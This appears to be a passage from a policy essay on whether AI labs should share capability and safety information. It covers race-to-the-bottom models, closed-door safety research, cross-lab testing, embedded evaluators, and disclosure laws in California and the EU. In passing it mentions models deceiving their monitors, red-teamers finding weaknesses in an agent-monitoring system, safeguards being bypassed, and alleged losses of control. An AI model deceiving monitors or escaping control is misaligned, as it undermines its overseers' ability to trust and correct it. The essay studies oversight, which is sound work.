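Labs would make fewer of these mistakes if they knew more about each other, but one model suggests that this knowledge can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

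A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The assumption that safety slows a lab down is realistic for at least some precautions. For instance, OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin.

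Suppose two teams' capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, so it holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

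If the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, each has a 50% chance of winning. Adding a small amount of safety, d, raises the value of a victory by d but lowers the chance of winning by d/μ, and losing instead of winning lowers a team's expected payoff by e·s. These effects balance when 1/2 = e·s/μ, so s = μ/(2e). If each team knows only its own capability, similar reasoning gives s = c/(1 + e). In both cases s cannot exceed 1.

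The chance of disaster can then be averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Assumptions | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of capability, extreme enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Narrower range, moderate enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. The effect is clearest when teams that knew nothing learn their own capabilities, but real labs already have a good idea of theirs. The useful comparison for real labs is between the last two columns, which show that learning about the rival raises the risk in one case and lowers it in the other.

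Publicity does the most harm when a race turns out to be close. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it is ahead by 0.8, the chance is 20%. Whether publicity helps on average depends on how often it reveals a wide gap and how much the teams mind losing.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) drop the assumption that the fastest team always wins and assume instead that a lead only makes victory more likely. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. They also find that when teams learn each other's capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less hard, while those that discover they are close cut more corners.

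Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a lab gains by taking a risk. Suppose Tarn has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that is 90% likely to be safe, and gets nothing if it loses. Its expected payoff is 0.45. If cutting safety to 80% makes victory certain, the payoff rises to 0.8. If the cut only raises the chance of victory to 52%, the payoff falls to about 0.42, so Tarn does better by staying careful.

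Neither result applies directly to everything a lab might disclose, because both models concern knowledge of capabilities and assume that safety work slows a team down. They leave out how a lab could benefit from hearing that a rival's model deceives its monitors, which might prompt the lab to check its own model. They also assume the race has one prize. If several companies can sell good models profitably, or if a careless lab loses customers and lawsuits, labs gain less by cutting safety.

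Even so, the models suggest that labs should be more willing to share safety findings and methods than figures showing who is ahead. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that publicly revealing a large shift of computing power to internal use might push a lab's competitors to speed up their own AI research. They suggest publishing summaries or giving the details privately to auditors and regulators. But Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead depends on this kind of information about its rivals.

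### Safety research that stays inside

Some labs may be withholding the safety research that would be most useful to share. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post by a participant in the MATS research programme, calls this "safety hoarding" when a lab does it for commercial gain. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start when regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab wasn't using it.

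The blogger is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. The evidence is mostly testimony from current and former staff:

- **OpenAI:** Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extinction-level risks was. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance when publishing such work.
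- **Google DeepMind:** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said it had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals.
- **Anthropic:** One researcher said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though not all of it. Another more recently described researchers as generally free to publish but short of time.

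French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, while Gao was talking about a much narrower field. Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure, so his experience is weak evidence about colleagues who are more easily discouraged.

Labs also have ordinary reasons for not publishing. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. A paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, has suggested that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI may become more likely to misbehave, which would be a reason to keep some findings out of the training data. The blogger thinks these reasons probably account for most unpublished work.

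The clearest evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge for commercial reasons comes from the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry said their companies treated this knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But a car company has to show its vehicles are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety knowledge is more valuable to it than to most AI labs. The study shows that hoarding is plausible at AI labs, but not how common it is there.

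An outsider can't tell from missing research alone whether a lab is hiding a good technique or an embarrassing problem. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the blogger that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution, which would make the published research give too optimistic a picture. Suppose Tarn finds ten problems and solves four. If it publishes all four solved problems but only two of the six unsolved ones, readers will think it solves 67% of the problems it finds, when the true figure is 40%.

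Rivals may know more than the public does. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and the blogger suggests this helps labs near each other share research. It doesn't help labs elsewhere or regulators. It also can't reliably trigger Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard, because Anthropic would need to know how well the safeguard worked and what it cost.

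### Who could tell the four internal states apart

Several more direct channels could reduce the need to guess what a lab has found. They differ in who gets the answer and in whether they can show that a lab did not test, found nothing, withheld a finding or missed a problem.

| Channel | Who sees the findings | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labs testing each other's models | Both labs, and the public if they publish | A fault in the model, but not whether its developer knew |
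| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Participating companies | Whatever a company chooses to share |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and others as far as the terms allow | Skipped tests, clean results and withheld findings, and some problems the lab missed |
| Reports required by California or the EU | Mainly regulators | Incidents and risks the lab knows about |
| Audits of compliance | The auditor and the lab, and others if the terms require it | Whether the lab carried out the steps it promised |
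| Whistleblowing | Managers or officials, sometimes the public | Skipped tests and withheld findings, but only if an employee knows |

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and each published its results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

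Tests like these replace speculation about a rival's model with measurements. They can also narrow down what the rival knew. If Anthropic needed only a few weeks to find a fault that OpenAI had not reported, OpenAI would be less likely to have tested well and found nothing. Anthropic would still not know whether OpenAI had missed the fault or withheld it. The exercise also covered only released models, so neither lab could have learned from it how far ahead the other was.

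The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, can pass on information that companies don't want to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed its March 2025 agreement to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the published terms don't appear to cover ways of making models safer, and that it is unclear how binding they are. In July 2026, OpenAI heard about the break-ins during its tests from Irregular, the supplier that had run the tests. Outsiders have little evidence of what information passes through the forum, though this case doesn't show that it failed.

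Evaluators who work inside a lab can read its test records, so they can tell a skipped test from a clean result or a suppressed one. They can also find what the lab has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards after the companies gave them access to non-public versions.

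In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, which goes further than its July policy. That policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the company but must not disclose confidential details.

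These terms are better for outsiders than those of METR's 2026 report, which let companies withdraw silently. But Anthropic can usually choose whether to have a review until it decides that a model is highly capable. Other labs also use outside testers, but don't give them this role. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on independent external testing, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Readers can learn from such a section that tests took place, but not whether the testers had full access to Google's own results.

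One evaluator with access to several labs could help with the clauses that depend on rivals. It could tell Anthropic whether every competitor had a strong safety case without sharing the details. The evaluator would find it harder to hide who was ahead. If it confirmed Anthropic's lead one month and declined the next, Anthropic would infer that someone was catching up, and the race might become more dangerous.

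### What the law requires labs to tell

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A missing report is now easier to interpret, because a lab with nothing to hide is less likely to omit one than it was when Grok 4 came out in 2025. But the summaries can still leave out individual tests.

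The quarterly summaries of risks from internal models and the reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. This will help rivals and the public estimate how common incidents are, but not identify which lab had one.

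The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe how they use the model themselves, including to develop or test other models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public sees much less than the AI Office. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published safety framework under California law and the public summary of its European one.

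Both sets of rules also cover changes to a developer's policy. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification, and signatories to the EU code must send updates to the AI Office. Zhu points out that neither jurisdiction requires a list of every change, so a regulator may have to compare the old and new versions itself.

Confidential reports can inform regulators without making rivals less likely to guess wrongly. If Tarn tells no one but the AI Office about its strong safeguards, OpenAI still has only public evidence when it compares Tarn's model with its own. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a short finding about each lab, such as whether the lab has completed its biology tests.

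Audits could supply findings of this kind, and Illinois law also provides for them. Their value depends on what the auditor has to assess. Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but it says the review will not cover "substantive outcomes". An auditor doing that kind of review could confirm that Tarn ran its biology tests on time without judging whether the tests were any good or the results alarming.

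The legal duties to report can't reveal incidents that a lab hasn't noticed, and they rely on the lab to decide what counts as serious. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests what investigators can add. It alleges that the company told them about far more losses of control than it had made public.

Employees can sometimes report what a lab leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It does not protect staff who give the same information to a newspaper, so rivals and the public may learn of a valid complaint only if the authorities act on it.

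Anthropic's rules go somewhat further. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that such an agreement exists. In March, it also published an updated policy on reporting breaches and protecting those who report them (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic also shares each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. If the public version concealed something serious and each of the 200 had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. Colleagues influence one another and share financial interests, so the real figure could be much lower. But their silence would be more informative than the silence of a small team whose members had all signed agreements like OpenAI's old ones.
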